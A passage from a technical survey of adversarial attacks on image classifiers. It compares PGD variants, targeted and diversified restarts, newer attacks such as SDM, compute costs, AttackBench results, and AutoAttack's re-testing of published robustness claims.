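On all ten models, one GAMA run lowered accuracy more than five Auto-PGD runs with the DLR loss, using a fifth of the passes. Accuracy after one GAMA run was 2.1 to 5.4 points lower than after one plain PGD run. Four more GAMA runs lowered it by another 0.1 to 0.4 points.

GAMA has more settings than Auto-PGD, including the starting value of λ and how quickly it falls. It also lacks DLR's protection against rescaled logits. If a defence made the logits large enough to turn every probability into 0 or 1, the gradients of the probabilities would vanish, as they do with cross-entropy.

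### One run per wrong label

An untargeted run can move toward a wrong label that it cannot reach, and a random restart then helps only if it leads toward a different wrong label. The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues instead gives each wrong label t its own run with the loss z_t − z_y, and counts any misclassification as a success.

Targeting each wrong label once takes nine runs on CIFAR-10. Suppose only one of the nine labels is reachable and 5% of random starts lead to it. Nine random restarts would find it 37% of the time, because most of them would head toward the same unreachable labels. Exactly one of the nine targeted runs aims at the reachable label, though it may still get stuck.

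Gowal and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier with C labels, C − 1 targeted runs, one for each wrong label, are enough to find the best possible perturbation. Each difference z_t − z_y is a linear function of the image, so it has no false peaks when the allowed set is convex, as it is under the usual norm limits. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, so it can have a separate peak for each wrong label.

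In a simulation of a million random linear classifiers with three labels, two random restarts of plain PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong label was reachable. With more labels, plain PGD did worse as the share of reachable labels fell. Evaluators most need restarts on well-defended models, but these tend to have few reachable labels, which makes random restarts least efficient on them.

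Adversarially trained deep networks are fairly close to linear near an image. Gowal and colleagues collected gradients at 100 random points around each test image. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the gradients lay mostly along a few directions, as they would for a nearly linear model.

They then compared the two attacks using runs of 1,000 steps and the same total number of passes:

| Network | Passes per image | Plain PGD | MultiTargeted |
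|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, where further restarts of the plain attack barely helped, Gowal and colleagues report that a single run targeted at each label did better than hundreds of plain restarts. On MNIST, plain restarts did better. The MNIST network is much less linear, so even a run aimed at the right target label can easily stop at a local maximum, and it is better to use the passes on many starts with one loss. A smaller and more linear MNIST network was more vulnerable to the targeted attack, which supports this explanation.

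ImageNet has a thousand labels, and a run for each would take too much compute, so attackers target only the labels with the highest logits on the original image. On three ImageNet networks, targeting just the top two beat plain PGD at equal compute. Under plain PGD, a network with special denoising layers scored higher than a similar one without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust.

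Croce and Hein also compared targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD. Their targeted DLR loss changes the denominator to z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero whenever the correct label had the highest logit and the target had the third highest.

One comparison used a single targeted run against each of nine labels and untargeted runs from five random starts. The targeted attack reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases outside MNIST. The median improvement was about 2.5 points and the largest was 12.48. In the one exception, the targeted attack was 1.07 points worse. Across nine MNIST models, it was worse on six, better on two and equal on one.

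The targeted attack also used more compute in this test, with 900 passes per image against 500, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap. When Sriramanan and colleagues went from one untargeted DLR run to five, accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points on any of their ten models. Four more runs would presumably have lowered it by even less.

How much targeting helps depends on the loss it replaces. Sriramanan and colleagues also ran a targeted form of GAMA once against each of the top five labels. It lowered accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.40 points more than five random restarts of ordinary GAMA, with the same 500 passes. GAMA's first steps already help select a label, so explicit targeting adds less.

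### Starting points that spread the outputs

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so two random starting points can differ in every pixel and still produce almost the same logits. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) measured this in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, using ten random starts for each of 100 images on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The starts were on average 1.42 apart in pixel space, about the distance expected by chance, but only 0.38 apart in logit space. The gradients at these points had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the runs began in nearly the same direction.

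This helps to interpret the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, in which runs ended far apart in pixel space at local maxima with similar loss. Distance between images is weak evidence of whether the runs pushed the model toward different errors. When Tashiro and colleagues ran plain PGD for 20 steps, its end points were 1.15 apart in pixels and only 0.57 in logits.

Their method adds a short search before each run:

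1. Draw a random image from the allowed set, as usual.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every label.
3. Take two steps of size ε that increase the weighted sum of the logits.
4. Start PGD from the resulting point.

The random weights send each restart towards a different combination of labels. This put the starting points 6.41 apart in logits, 17 times as far as before, and lowered the similarity of their gradients to 0.67. The extra search takes two passes per restart. Longer searches did no better, and average accuracy stayed between 44.42% and 44.47% for every combination of step count, from 2 to 16, and step size that Tashiro and colleagues report.

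Across six published defences, 20 restarts of 20 steps from these diversified starting points left accuracy 0.8 to 17.0 points lower than 20 ordinary restarts did. On one of the six, accuracy was 62.63% after a single plain run, 61.93% after 20 ordinary restarts, and 57.43% after 20 diversified ones. An evaluator who saw only the first two numbers might well have concluded that restarts don't help against this model.

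The method outperformed plain PGD only after several restarts. After one run it was weaker, presumably because a random direction is as likely to favour the correct label as to oppose it.

Results on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues allow a comparison with the attacks of Gowal and colleagues:

| Attack | Runs × steps | Passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.03% |
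| Diversified starts | 20 × 22 | 440 | 44.32% |
| Plain PGD, tuned | 180 × 1,000 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 180 × 1,000 | 180,000 | 44.05% |
| Diversified starts, tuned | 20 × 160 | 3,200 | 43.99% |

The diversified starts beat tuned plain PGD with about 1/400 of the passes. Tashiro and colleagues describe their attack as about 50 times faster than MultiTargeted, but MultiTargeted had levelled off well before its last pass, so it would probably have scored nearly as well with far fewer passes. Accuracy under the two attacks differs by six images in 10,000.

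On MNIST, diversified starts helped little, lowering accuracy from 90.31% to 90.06% with 20 restarts. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the method helps more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because models for those datasets are less linear, so random pixel noise is less reliable at varying their outputs. But Gowal and colleagues compared two adversarially trained networks and found the MNIST model less linear. A more likely reason is that attacks on MNIST get stuck at local maxima of the loss rather than aim for the wrong label, which would also explain why targeting did not help there.

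Variety in the output should matter more with a thousand labels, and one test on ImageNet is consistent with this. Tashiro and colleagues gave each image a random target label and attacked an adversarially trained network with 20 restarts of 50 steps. The attack reached the target for 30.9% of images from ordinary starts and 36.5% from diversified ones. When any error counted, diversified starts lowered accuracy by only one point, from 43.3% to 42.3%.

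GAMA also changes the starting point, but more simply. It randomly sets each number in δ to +ε or −ε, so each run begins at a corner of the allowed set. On CIFAR-10, this start is 1.74 from the original image, while an ordinary random start is about 1.00 away. Sriramanan and colleagues expect the gradients to be more reliable there, and in their tests the change made 100-step attacks stronger.

### Designs from 2024 to 2026

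*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) returns to the margin between probabilities as the basis for its Probability Margin Attack, and reports better results than the strongest earlier single attacks. The paper also tests adversarially trained ImageNet models on a million images, whereas most studies use 10,000 or fewer.

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), published by Liu, Hu and colleagues in May 2026, combines a probability margin with a fixed sequence of losses. They motivate it with a failure of cross-entropy that they call "high-loss non-adversarial examples". On one image, a failed PGD attempt had a cross-entropy of 1.20, while another attack succeeded with 1.06.

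To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues looked for images on which PGD failed and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded. They found 190 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. PGD's failed attempts had a higher average cross-entropy than the successful ones, so increasing that loss further would not have guaranteed success. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190 images.

An SDM run consists of cycles, each cycle of stages, and each stage of steps. With 500 steps there are four cycles of five stages, and every stage has 25 steps. The first stage simply lowers the probability of the correct label. In stage n, from the second to the fifth, the attack maximises a ratio. While the model is still right, the ratio is

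(p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p_(n))

where p_r is the probability of the leading wrong label and p_(n) is the nth-largest probability. (The full formula also covers points that already fool the model and adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.)

In the second stage, p_(2) is p_r, so the denominator is just the tiny constant and the attack increases the plain probability margin. From the third stage on, lowering p_(n) increases the denominator and brings the negative ratio closer to zero. The attack therefore lowers the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth labels in turn, which frees probability for the leading rival. DLR has a similar effect on the third label, but SDM does this for several labels and starts each stage where the previous one ended.

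Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at the standard ℓ∞ limit. The averages below are success rates, so higher means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Runs × steps | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 1 × 500 | 49.26% |
| Auto-PGD | 10 × 50 | 50.07% |
| Carlini-Wagner, kept within the limit | 1 × 500 | 52.47% |
| SDM | 1 × 500 | 54.30% |

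SDM was 5.0 points ahead of plain PGD and 1.8 ahead of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Much of its lead over PGD may therefore come from not using cross-entropy, an option attackers had long before 2026. These tests compared SDM with PGD, Auto-PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the AutoAttack ensemble, so they do not show whether it is better than GAMA, MultiTargeted or diversified starts. On six ImageNet networks with 100 steps, SDM's average lead over plain PGD was 1.7 points.

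SDM's advantage disappears at large perturbation limits. In Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead from 16 pixel levels upwards, with a success rate of 92.93% against SDM's 92.63% at 16, although they write that SDM was strongest at every limit they tried. Both attacks succeed on nearly every image at those limits, so a better search can add little.

Liu and colleagues chose SDM's settings by trial and error. With ten steps, five stages of two steps had an average success rate 3.4 points higher than two stages of five. With 20 or 50 steps, the arrangements they tried differed by less than 0.2 points. They recommend an arrangement for each run length up to 1,000 steps, but acknowledge that a new architecture or dataset may need fresh tuning. With Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps.

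## Evidence on run time and from comparisons at equal compute

For any version of PGD, most of the compute depends on the number of forward-backward passes, which is images × restarts × steps. Ten restarts of 40 steps on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 take 4 million passes, or slightly fewer if the evaluator skips images that the model already mislabels. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) puts the compute for 20 PGD steps at roughly 40 times that of classifying the image once, which implies that a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. At that rate, ten restarts of 40 steps take as much compute as classifying the whole test set about 800 times.

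The run time depends on the network. Liu and colleagues timed PGD on an L40S, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). With a ResNet-34, a mid-sized image network, one step on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images took 12.24 milliseconds, or about 10,500 passes per second. At that speed, 4 million passes take 6.4 minutes. With ViT-B, a larger network, and ImageNet pictures, a step took 376.79 milliseconds, so 4 million passes would take 3.3 hours.

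### Stopping at the first success

The average and the worst case over restarts are calculated from the same R runs, so they take the same compute if every run is completed. An evaluator who wants only the worst case can use fewer passes by dropping an image as soon as one run succeeds on it.

Run j is then necessary only if the j − 1 runs before it all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(j−1). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of runs on an image:

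1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(R−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^R) / p

With p = 0.2 and a limit of ten runs, an image takes 4.46 runs on average instead of 10. If p is 0, every term in the sum is 1 and the image takes all R runs.

| p | Up to 10 runs | Up to 100 runs | Up to 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.46 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.56 | 63.4 | 100 |
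| 0.001 | 9.96 | 95.2 | 632 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Raising the maximum number of restarts adds almost no computation on easy images. Nearly all the extra passes go to images that the attack rarely or never breaks.

A run that checks its predictions can also stop as soon as it succeeds, but failed runs still go to full length. With p = 0.2 and up to ten restarts of 40 steps, an image has 3.57 failed runs on average. If a successful run takes five steps, the image needs about 147 passes on average instead of 400, and 97% of them are in failed runs.

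Liu and colleagues give a single success rate for each attack they timed. The table combines their ResNet-34 timing with the formulas for repeated runs to show average success, worst-case success and run time together. It covers ten restarts of 40 steps on 10,000 images, under four invented assumptions about p, and counts all 40 steps of every run.

| How p varies across images | Average | Worst case | Runs per image, with stopping | Time, with stopping |
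|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 20% | 89.3% | 4.46 | 2.8 minutes |
| A fifth at 1, the rest at 0 | 20% | 20% | 8.20 | 5.2 minutes |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 50% | 90.9% | 2.93 | 1.9 minutes |
| Mostly close to 0 | 20% | 49.8% | 6.53 | 4.2 minutes |

Without stopping, all four take 6.4 minutes. Stopping saves least in the second row, where restarts also break no additional images. With up to 100 restarts, runs per image would rise only to 5.0 in the first row but to 80.2 in the second, where 99.8% of runs would be on images that never break.

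The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mahdi and colleagues tested is close to the second row, since 20 runs instead of one lowered its accuracy by only 0.41 points. With stopping, the images that none of the 20 runs broke would account for about 95% of the passes. On 10,000 images, the last ten runs would break four more images and use about 2.1 million passes, roughly five times as many as attacking the whole test set once.

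### Longer runs or more runs

With 400 passes per image, an evaluator can make ten runs of 40 steps or one run of 400. Let p_K be the chance that a run of K steps succeeds. Then R short runs are better than one run R times as long if

1 − (1 − p_K)^R > p_RK

Suppose a ten-step run succeeds 2% of the time. At least one of five such runs will succeed 9.6% of the time, so a single 50-step run is better only if it succeeds more often than that. It may well do so if ten steps are too few to make much progress, because short runs then fail from almost every start. Once runs are long enough for the loss to level off, new starts are usually a better use of passes than more steps. On the network that Mahdi and colleagues tested, the loss had levelled off by 40 steps.

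Other networks take far more steps to attack. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* reports attacks on 42 pretrained encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, at 10 and at 200 steps with the same number of restarts. On ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived the 10-step attack and only 8.4% survived the 200-step attack. On DINO ViT-S/16, the longer attack lowered survival by just 2.0 percentage points. Survival fell by at least 20 points on 17 of the 42 encoders.

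Nobody tested 20 times as many short runs with the same total number of passes, so these results don't show whether more restarts or longer runs make better use of compute. But each image already had ten runs, five at each of two step sizes, and on ViT-B/16 these did not make up for too few steps. Four robust encoders lost no accuracy when the attack went from 10 steps to 200. This is weak evidence about robust models in general, because the perturbation limit was so small that the typical image on these encoders was far from being misclassified.

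The longer attack took 41.03 GPU-hours instead of 2.15, or 19 times as long for 20 times as many steps. (An appendix gives the same two figures as a range of costs per encoder. They make more sense as totals for all 42, which would mean about 500 passes per second in both attacks.)

An evaluator who can't afford 200 steps for every model has to decide which ones to test further. The survival rate after ten steps was no help. Its rank correlation with the later drop was −0.006, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A quantity called drift was much more useful:

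drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L

D₁₀ is how far the ten-step attack lowers the margin between the correct label and its closest rival, D₁ is how far a single step lowers it, and L is how far a single step would lower it if the network were exactly linear. If L is 2.0 and the two attacks lower the margin by 2.6 and 1.2, the drift is (2.6 − 1.2)/2.0 = 0.7. Encoders with a high median drift tended to lose more points under the longer attack, with a rank correlation of 0.811. Presumably, if the loss surface curves enough for steps two to ten to matter, later steps are likely to matter too. If there were only enough compute to run the long attack on 11 encoders, the 11 with the highest drift would all have been among the 17 that lost at least 20 points, compared with five of the 11 chosen by survival rate.

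The encoder rankings from one and five restarts had a correlation above 0.97, but they ranked encoders by drift, so they don't show that one restart is enough to rank models by robust accuracy. Drift from one restart also predicted the later drop somewhat less well across all 42 encoders, with a correlation of 0.717.

The same kind of measurement can show which surviving images are worth more passes. Extending the attack from 200 steps to 500 on five encoders broke none of the 478 survivors on which a single step had achieved more than 70% of the linear prediction and later steps had added less than 30%. It broke 79 of the 283 survivors (28%) on which the single step had achieved less than 30% and later steps had added more than 70%. Survivors take most of the passes, so an evaluator could save many passes by concentrating on the second group.

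### Parallel and sequential restarts

The steps of a run must happen in order, because each one needs the gradient at the point the previous step reached. Restarts don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process several at once.

Running restarts in parallel saves time if the GPU has spare capacity. When Liu and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 128 CIFAR-10 images, the time per PGD step rose from 7.30 to 12.24 milliseconds. Four restarts of 32 images would therefore take about 12 milliseconds per step in parallel and 29 one after another. With ViT-B on ImageNet, a step took 92.21 milliseconds for 32 images and 376.79 for 128, so four restarts would take about as long either way.

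Running all the restarts of an image at once also loses the compute saved by stopping early. With p = 0.2, the attack makes all ten runs instead of an average of 4.46. On a large test set, it is better to fill each batch with different images and replace those that break with new ones. Parallel restarts make more sense for an attacker with a single image, or for an evaluator with only a few unbroken images left. In those cases, ten parallel runs of 40 steps can finish much sooner than one run of 400 steps, even though both take 400 passes.

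### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave all attacks the same maximum number of passes to compare them fairly. It tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of these on four ImageNet models. The implementations came from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code.

Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which equals 1,000 forward-backward passes. AttackBench wraps the model to count every call. Once an attack reaches the maximum, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so further steps achieve nothing. The wrapper also keeps the best perturbation found, even if the library returns only the last one.

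AttackBench scores an attack by the smallest successful change it finds for each image. PGD works within a fixed limit on the change, so the benchmark has to run it at several limits. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the benchmark starts with a limit of one pixel level, doubles it after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has found one limit that is too small and one that is large enough, it narrows the gap between them. It makes ten attempts in all, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

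The results give a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation limit, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. The optimality score is

(a·ε₀ − A) / (a·ε₀ − A*)

Here a is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and A is the area under the attack's curve. A* is the area for all the attacks combined, using the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. ε₀ is the smallest limit at which this combination breaks every image. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of a·ε₀, which is 9 if a is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 pixel levels. If A* is 3 and A is 3.6, the attack scores (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3), or 90%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better on any image.

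Under the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD averaged 97.5% over the five CIFAR-10 models, and its targeted version averaged 97.6%. The best of five PGD implementations, from the AdvLib library, averaged 93.2%. FGSM averaged 62.9% with 20 backward passes per image, so PGD scored about 30 points higher with about 50 times as many passes.

The choice of library can affect run time more than the choice of attack. The table shows results for one undefended CIFAR-10 network, including the average number of passes per image. The times appear to be for a batch of 128 images.

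| Attack and library | Optimality score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, original code | 99.0% | 958 | 938 | 711.5 |
| Auto-PGD, AdvLib | 97.9% | 1,000 | 990 | 263.7 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9% | 1,000 | 990 | 260.9 |
| PGD, Foolbox | 95.4% | 1,000 | 990 | 727.3 |
| PGD, ART | 77.4% | 1,010 | 980 | 798.6 |
| FGSM, Torchattacks | 56.2% | 40 | 20 | 7.8 |

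Auto-PGD beat PGD by one point in AdvLib, but the PGD implementations in AdvLib and ART were almost 20 points apart with nearly the same number of passes. Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation with its default settings, so different defaults may explain much of the gap. The best library also depended on the norm. Under ℓ2, AdvLib's PGD averaged 54.7% on the five models, and Torchattacks' version averaged 83.0%.

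### Why passes and seconds disagree

PGD took almost three times as long in Foolbox as in AdvLib with the same number of passes. AdvLib is the only one of the libraries that lets each image in a batch have its own perturbation limit. AttackBench's search soon assigns different limits to different images, so the other libraries probably have to split the batch into smaller groups, which use the GPU less efficiently.

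Two other measurements fit this explanation. On a much faster network, where small batches are most wasteful, PGD took 2.8 seconds in AdvLib and 28.3 in Foolbox. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, Foolbox's basic iterative method took 10.2 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 10.0. With full batches, the Foolbox attack had often taken more than twice as long as the AdvLib one.

Most evaluations use the same limit for every image, so this slowdown shouldn't affect them. Liu and colleagues found that the time per step differed by less than 20% between PGD, Auto-PGD and their own attack, SDM. The number of passes is therefore a good guide to run time when one group runs several attacks with similar code on the same network.

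The number of steps is a less reliable measure of compute than the number of passes. Some implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, so each step takes two backward passes instead of one.

### When restarts use up the passes

ART's version of Auto-PGD got one of the lowest scores in AttackBench because of its default number of restarts. It makes five random starts, while the original makes one. Under the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the changes, the original averaged 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues explain that the extra starts used up the passes at the first few limits, so the attack ended before it could try smaller ones. ART's version still fooled the models on almost every image, but with much larger changes than necessary.

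The extra starts may not be the only cause, because ART's version also makes about two forward passes for every backward pass, which uses up the total faster. The gap between the two versions also varied a lot. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ART's version averaged 77.5% and the original 97.5%. Under ℓ2, ART's version scored 95.8% on the undefended network, 2.1 points below the original, but 54.3% on an adversarially trained network where the original scored 96.0%.

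This shows that two attacks with the same total compute may not be comparable if one divides its passes badly. It is not evidence against restarts in an ordinary test, which uses one perturbation limit and so has no search over limits to cut short.

### SDM with 10 to 1,000 steps

The same issue affects a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who ran SDM and three older attacks with totals of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps. They split Auto-PGD's steps among five restarts for totals up to 100 and ten restarts for larger totals, so with a total of ten steps, each run had only two. Auto-PGD did poorly at 10 and 20 steps and levelled off only after 500. Liu and colleagues conclude that Auto-PGD is unsuitable when compute is very limited, but a single run of 10 or 20 steps might have done much better.

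The results for SDM itself are more informative because it was run once, continuously. They are success rates on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at the standard ℓ∞ limit. MART is a variant of adversarial training.

| Attack and total steps | ResNet-34, standard | ResNet-34, MART | WideResNet-28-10, standard | WideResNet-28-10, MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDM, 10 | 56.87% | 52.78% | 58.37% | 56.62% |
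| SDM, 20 | 58.34% | 54.21% | 59.94% | 58.29% |
| SDM, 50 | 58.65% | 54.36% | 60.19% | 58.44% |
| SDM, 500 | 58.79% | 54.43% | 60.31% | 58.59% |
| PGD, 500 | 56.55% | 48.47% | 57.88% | 51.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 500 | 56.28% | 53.70% | 58.14% | 57.70% |
| Auto-PGD, 10 × 50 | 57.28% | 49.37% | 58.36% | 52.46% |

On all four networks, ten steps of SDM succeeded more often than 500 steps of PGD, using a fiftieth of the passes. Each SDM step took 2% to 12% longer than a PGD step, so the reduction in run time would be nearly as large. Ten steps of SDM did better than 500 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two networks with standard adversarial training, but worse on the two with MART. Twenty steps of SDM beat every older attack in the table.

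Going from 20 steps to 500 raised SDM's success by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so most of the 500 passes added very little, at least for this attack.

The ten-step results may slightly overstate SDM's performance, because Liu and colleagues chose the arrangement of its stages by testing on these same networks. With the other arrangement they tried, ten steps of SDM succeeded on 55.10% of images on the first network, a lower rate than PGD reached with 500 steps.

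### Reusing computation between steps

Hou and colleagues tried to reduce the computation in each pass. Each PGD step changes the image only slightly, so many layers receive almost the same input as in the previous step. Their method, Spiking-PGD, reuses a layer's previous output if the relative change in that layer's input since the previous step is below a threshold.

Reusing a layer's stored output would normally make the gradient through that layer zero, because the stored output has no computational link to the current image. Spiking-PGD avoids this by sending the gradient back through the layer as if the layer had just computed that output.

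This should work best on adversarially trained networks, which also take the most passes to attack. In one late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the relative change in the input fell from 9.1% at the start of the attack to 0.6% within five steps. In an ordinarily trained version, it fell from 46.7% to 9.5%.

Hou and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. At equal compute, it lowered accuracy more than PGD did, especially when compute was very limited. But they measured compute as the share of layer operations that the attack carries out in full, relative to 20 ordinary steps, and did not measure run time. The reused layers still need a computation in the backward pass, so run time probably falls by less than the measured compute.

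The paper also uses Spiking-PGD for adversarial training, lowering the threshold gradually so that later training relies on more exact attacks. Ordinary adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 48.75%. Spiking-PGD gave 48.88% with 56% of the computation, 47.45% with 44%, and 43.66% with 28%. The abstract reports comparable performance with 30% of the original computation, but in these results, cutting computation to 28% lowered robust accuracy by about five points. A fixed threshold did better than the gradual schedule with a similar amount of computation, giving 48.78% with 45%.

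## Evidence from re-tests of published defences

Most robust-accuracy figures come from the defence's designers, who choose the attack and how long to run it. In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench later adopted as its standard test.

### What AutoAttack runs

| Part | How it searches | Most it can use on one image |
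|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | climbs the loss within the limit | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | aims at nine wrong labels in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the nearest misclassified point | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | tries random changes without gradients | 5,000 queries |

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat and moves towards the closest point on it. It tries to make the change to the image as small as possible, and succeeds if the result is within the perturbation limit. Square Attack is a black-box attack, which means it uses only the model's output scores. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. Each query takes one forward pass.

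AutoAttack has the same settings for every model, so the user has nothing to tune. It uses its compute on different losses, target labels and search methods, rather than repeating any search from a new random start.

An image counts as robust only if all four parts fail on it, so the result is a per-input worst case over different attacks. The parts run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so only an unbroken image takes the full 1,000 Auto-PGD steps, 900 FAB steps and 5,000 black-box queries. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, and a FAB step takes one of each, the total is equivalent to about 4,400 forward-backward passes, with the black-box search using over half. The true total is somewhat higher, because a FAB step takes more compute than an Auto-PGD step.

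### The 2020 audit

The main audit covered 49 deterministic models. AutoAttack's figure was below the published one for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. The median reduction was 3.9 points. The largest was on an MNIST model, whose accuracy fell from a published 64.25% to zero. (Some papers had tested only a subset of images, so small differences may not mean much.)

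For 36 models the reduction was less than 10 points, which is about what one would expect if the original attack was sound but somewhat weak. For most of the other 13, the original attack seems to have failed outright.

These failures had distorted the rankings. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at the standard ℓ∞ limit, the one with the highest published accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and ranked 17th. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% and ranked tenth.

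Most of the improvement came from targeted Auto-PGD, which alone lowered accuracy below the published figure on 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. Combining all four parts lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points beyond the best single part on 14 of those 25 CIFAR-10 models, and by at most 2.17 points on any of them.

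The other parts mainly guard against the failure of any one part, since an evaluator can't know in advance which will fail. Targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points behind the best part on any model, while each of the other three was more than 58 points behind at least once.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences. Accuracy was below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. They averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step. For each image, they kept the adversarial example that the model misclassified most often in five tries, and measured average accuracy on those examples. A single unlucky draw of the model's noise therefore didn't count as a successful attack.

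### 180 restarts against four different attacks

Four models from the audit show when restarts are a good substitute for a different attack and when they are not. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | No attack | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 86.28 | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
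| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

AutoAttack went below the published figure on every model except the network of Qin and colleagues. They had tested their network with a variant of PGD, using 180 restarts of 200 steps. That is 36,000 passes for an unbroken image, about eight times as many as AutoAttack needs. The two results differ by 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000.

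The total of 180 suggests that the runs may have been 20 at each of the nine wrong labels, as in the MultiTargeted tests of Gowal and colleagues, rather than blind restarts. Either way, targeted Auto-PGD came within 0.04 points of the published figure with 900 passes per image, a fortieth of the number used in the 180 runs.

FAB and Square Attack then broke at most one more image, although they account for roughly three quarters of AutoAttack's compute on this model. On a network with useful gradients, these two attacks add almost nothing, and running many restarts gives an accurate result but takes a lot of compute.

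### When the loss is the problem

Pang and colleagues introduced their network in a paper proposing a replacement for the usual training loss. As mentioned earlier, Auto-PGD failed on this network with cross-entropy but succeeded on nearly every image with the DLR loss, so targeting could add little.

The black-box Square Attack reduced accuracy to 35.82%, while the white-box attack on cross-entropy reduced it only to 89.48%. The white-box attack had access to the complete model and still did 54 points worse, so its search must have missed adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues list such a result as a warning sign that robustness has been overestimated, and the usual explanation is gradient masking.

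Random restarts are a poor fix for this kind of failure, because they change the starting point but keep the same loss. If following the loss fails from almost every starting point, the single-run success probability p is tiny. With p = 0.001 and runs of 100 steps, breaking an image takes about 100,000 passes on average. Changing the loss and targeting each label takes at most 900 passes.

If the gradient is exactly zero, restarts do even worse, because each of the R restarts is just a random guess. The 2019 CIFAR-10 model with almost no cross-entropy gradient was close to this case. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the targeted version lowered it to 41.16%.

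### When the gradients are the problem

Auto-PGD left the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at 90.57% accuracy with either loss, while Square Attack lowered it to 88.56%. Square Attack was the strongest component attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models in the audit.

This network's gradients are still somewhat useful, however. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, plain PGD with 1.8 million passes per image reached 88.21% on what appears to be the same network. Square Attack was nearly as effective with 5,000 forward passes, equivalent to about 2,500 forward-backward passes. PGD could find the same sort of weakness, but good starting points were so rare that it needed about 700 times as much compute. Gradient masking thus varies in degree, and enough restarts can overcome mild cases.

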